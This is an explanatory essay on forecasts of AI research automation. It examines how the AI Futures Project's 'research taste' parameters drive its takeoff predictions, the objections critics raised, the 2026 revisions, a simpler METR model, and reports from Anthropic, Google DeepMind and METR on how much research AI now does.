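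AI 2027, the forecasters' earlier scenario, was more aggressive. With its median settings, each doubling took about two-thirds as long as the last. That forecast had no taste slope. For each milestone, the forecasters estimated how long people would need to reach the next one without AI help, then divided that time by how much AI would speed them up. In the example Lifland gave from memory, three years of human work at five times the speed takes three-fifths of a year. He considers the estimates of human working time the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

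The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change between the two forecasts to how fast AI taste improves. So replacing a rough guess with data from other skills was enough to change the median case from acceleration to a slowdown.

A slowdown in this calculation doesn't mean slow progress overall, since companies will also keep buying chips. In the middle simulation, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in five years. Lifland's own median estimate was two years, and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Lifland expected faster progress mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

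### Where the numbers come from

Estimates of how much research taste varies between people come mostly from surveys. Lifland thinks people at AI companies have at least some intuition about how much better their best researchers are than the median. This is a reasonable place to start, but these people see their colleagues' results, which depend on luck, computing budgets and collaborators as well as taste. If they attribute the effects of these other factors to taste, they will probably overestimate how much taste varies.

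The December post describes the skills behind the slope only as "a variety of metrics" and refers readers to the model's documentation for the list. If most of these skills are easy to score, the slope is probably too high for research skill. If the slope were 30% lower, at 0.95 SDs per OOM, each doubling would take about 75% longer than the last, instead of 20% longer.

The starting level of AI taste is the weakest of the inputs. Kokotajlo checked it by looking at the point in his forecast where AI makes coders ten times faster, in May 2030. In the forecast, AI taste equals that of the median researcher at an AI company by then, which sounded about right to him. In October 2026, more than three years before that date, TasteVal found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the human experts in the study. TasteVal tests only short experiments on set problems, so this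 doesn't show that Opus 5.5 has the overall taste of a median researcher, but it does suggest the starting level was too low.

TasteVal could also replace the borrowed slope if it had a distribution of human scores. The model defines taste as the value a researcher gets from a given amount of computing for experiments, and TasteVal measures nearly the same thing.

β has the firmest basis of the four. The forecasters run the model from the early or mid-2010s and choose the value that fits the progress since then. The result still depends on how they measure past software progress and research effort, and on ideas continuing to get harder to find at the historical rate.

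### Objections and replies

Kwa doubted the exponential formula for taste. He had no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the median would have ideas 50 times better (3.7³ ≈ 50). Nine SDs is almost exactly the level of the "superintelligent AI researcher", so his objection affects a milestone that the forecast relies on.

One of the forecasters replied that the limit on taste makes growth slower than exponential in practice, and that the formula is a good approximation around the human range. The evidence was a survey of 12 people. If taste is lognormal, each SD should multiply it by the same factor throughout the distribution. For example, if the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the taste of the median one, they should have about 2.15 times that of someone at the 90th percentile. The forecasters compared the gain per SD above the 90th percentile with the gain per SD above the median.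 The median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind, so the answers fit the formula well.

The forecaster rightly advised taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt". It recorded twelve people's impressions of a quantity that nobody has measured. Even if they were right, their answers extend only to about 3 SDs, while the forecast uses the formula up to 9 SDs and beyond. The survey addresses an objection about how taste is distributed among humans, but Kwa's example was about AI far outside the human range.

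Kwa also questioned averaging taste across a company's staff. In an average, the top 0.3% of researchers contribute only about 1% of the total (0.3% × 3.7). He suspected that they matter much more because they can set the direction for everyone else. If he is right, AI that replaces weaker researchers would help less than the model predicts, and most of the benefit would come later and more suddenly, once AI had better taste than the people in charge.

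The forecasters largely accepted this. They had planned to replace the average with another formula but ran out of time. A more faithful version would have to give each person and each AI system its own budget for experiments, which they thought would be quite complicated. They added that the model ignores ways human and AI taste might complement each other.

Another commenter argued that taste comes from experience with experiments rather than from a general ability, and that it loses value as the field moves into areas where that experience no longer applies. In the AI Futures Model, AI taste depends only on effective compute. If the commenter is right, taste should also depend on how many relevant experiments an AI system has learned from and how quickly the field is changing. Very fast progress could make existing taste obsolete sooner, although it would also produce more experiments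 to learn from.

The commenters also disagreed about whether anyone had already measured AI taste. Kwa wrote that someone needed to run experiments on it. Someone replied that the studies by Si and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues showed that models from about a year earlier were roughly at the level of a PhD student from a top institution. But those studies report group averages and majority votes, so they can't show where a model would rank among individual students.

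### Revisions in 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median forecasts for an "Automated Coder" earlier. This is an AI that a company would keep even if it meant laying off all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026). They listed reasons related to coding, such as faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6, and did not mention any new evidence about research taste.

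The forecasters changed the taste settings in their next revision, later in 2026, after seeing early results from a forthcoming test of research taste, apparently TasteVal. Lifland raised his median estimate of the slope from 2.1 to 2.3, and of the ratio between a top researcher's taste and a typical (median) researcher's from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead, a colleague, chose 2.69 for the slope and 4.35 for the ratio. Kokotajlo kept his existing estimates of 3 and 4 because his slope was already higher than theirs.

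These slopes must be in a different unit from SDs per OOM, since 2.1 SDs per OOM would make m about 0.39, well above the 0.248 in the median case. If the unit stayed the same between revisions, they can be converted by scaling them so that 2.1 equals 1.35 SDs per OOM. With β kept at 0.315 for everyone, the differences look like this:

| Forecaster | Slope (SDs per OOM, converted) | Top researcher's taste | m | Length of each doubling |
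|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 1.35 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer than the last |
| Lifland, revised | 1.48 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 1.73 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 1.93 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

The forecasters may have different values for β, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that when three people work together and have seen the same evidence, some of their estimates can imply a slowdown while others imply an acceleration. Separately, the same revision made very fast takeoffs less likely because the model now accounts for the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it benefits from better software.

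For coding, the forecasters found a substitute they preferred to time horizons. They estimate how much AI speeds up a company's programmers and extend that trend. Kokotajlo's medians were a current speedup of 2 times, a doubling of the gain (the speedup minus 1) every five months, and 20 times as the level of an Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

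Forecasters have no comparable trend to extend for research taste. Kokotajlo wrote in December that AI's research taste would probably start to improve significantly around when AI sped up coding 10-fold or 100-fold. He called this a reasonable guess and trusted it somewhat more than the model's method of inferring taste from a time horizon.

### Forecasting without taste

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes Kwa's model, which has 8 parameters instead of 33. The model forecasts the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, without separating coding from research taste. Kwa regards early taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and ignores the superhuman taste that might come later.

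In Kwa's model, if AI can do a share f of the tasks almost instantly, research labor becomes 1 / (1 − f) times as productive. He put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a speedup of 1.3 to 2 times. The share then rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. The median simulation passes 99% in late 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

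If Kwa is right, very large effects don't depend on the taste slope. But his parameters are also educated guesses, based on other forecasts and on asking around. He counts research taste among the tasks in the total, and so assumes that AI will take it over along the same smooth curve as the rest. If taste is much harder to automate, the automated share could stall below 99%. Kwa also says that his model can't predict how fast progress would be after AI surpasses the best researchers, which is what the taste slope is used to estimate.

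A small study shows how much direct measurement of research skill might change forecasts. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) reports that the superforecasters gave a median 8% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. When asked to suppose that tests had shown AI beating human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, they raised this to 18%. The experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%.

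The experts may already have expected such a test result, or they may have thought that chips would limit progress no matter how good the AI was. Either way, the group was so small that the medians could easily have been different.

### What AI companies report

AI companies can directly observe AI taking part in real research, which is not possible with outside benchmarks. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

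This figure measures how much work Anthropic hands over to AI. A company might let AI lead a project as soon as the result is good enough, and AI is so cheap that this could make sense even where a good researcher would do better. Suppose a company hands over a type of project once AI succeeds 80% of the time. If AI's success rate on many routine projects is just under 80%, a small improvement could raise the share of work handed over by 25 percentage points within months, while barely changing the AI's percentile among researchers.

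Comparing the figure with Kwa's S-curve supports this reading. On his assumptions, going from 1% to 26% requires effective compute to grow at least 200-fold, but it grows only about 3.6-fold in half a year. Kwa also estimated that AI could already do 25–50% of the tasks in January, before Anthropic put the share that Claude led at under 1%, so being able to do a task is evidently very different from leading the work.

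In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The report doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a company can hand over a lot of work to AI without getting much faster overall. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the company would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), or less if a chip shortage delayed its experiments.

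The pace of a company's progress is also a poor measure of AI skill, because it depends on budgets, staff, chips and how hard the remaining problems are. An AI system with excellent taste would not affect that pace if nobody let the system choose experiments.

Kanke reports that METR's assessment of AI agents inside four leading companies found no sign that people there had handed over decisions about budgets or the research agenda. METR (2026) says the project's broad analysis and deep access let it drop caveats that earlier assessments needed. But the assessment dates from February and March 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research by the company's own estimate, so the situation may have changed by August.

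The finding is relevant to research taste because setting an agenda largely means choosing problems. But companies may leave that choice to people even if AI could make it well. Executives are accountable for large budgets, and a company worried about losing control of its AI has good reason not to let it direct research. Human control of the agenda is therefore only weak evidence that AI has poor taste.

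Employees' own estimates of how much AI increases the speed or value of their work don't show whether the AI or the researcher had the better ideas. Participants in METR's (2026) survey on AI use reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR asked about value because people tend to think about speed instead, which usually gives a higher figure. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

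Companies could publish more useful data if they sorted their internal usage logs by task, as Epoch AI suggests, so that "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next" appear separately. That would show whether companies are handing over decisions that require taste to AI. To measure AI's skill at those decisions, a company would also have to compare the results of experiments chosen by AI with those of experiments chosen by researchers of known ability who had the same computing budget.
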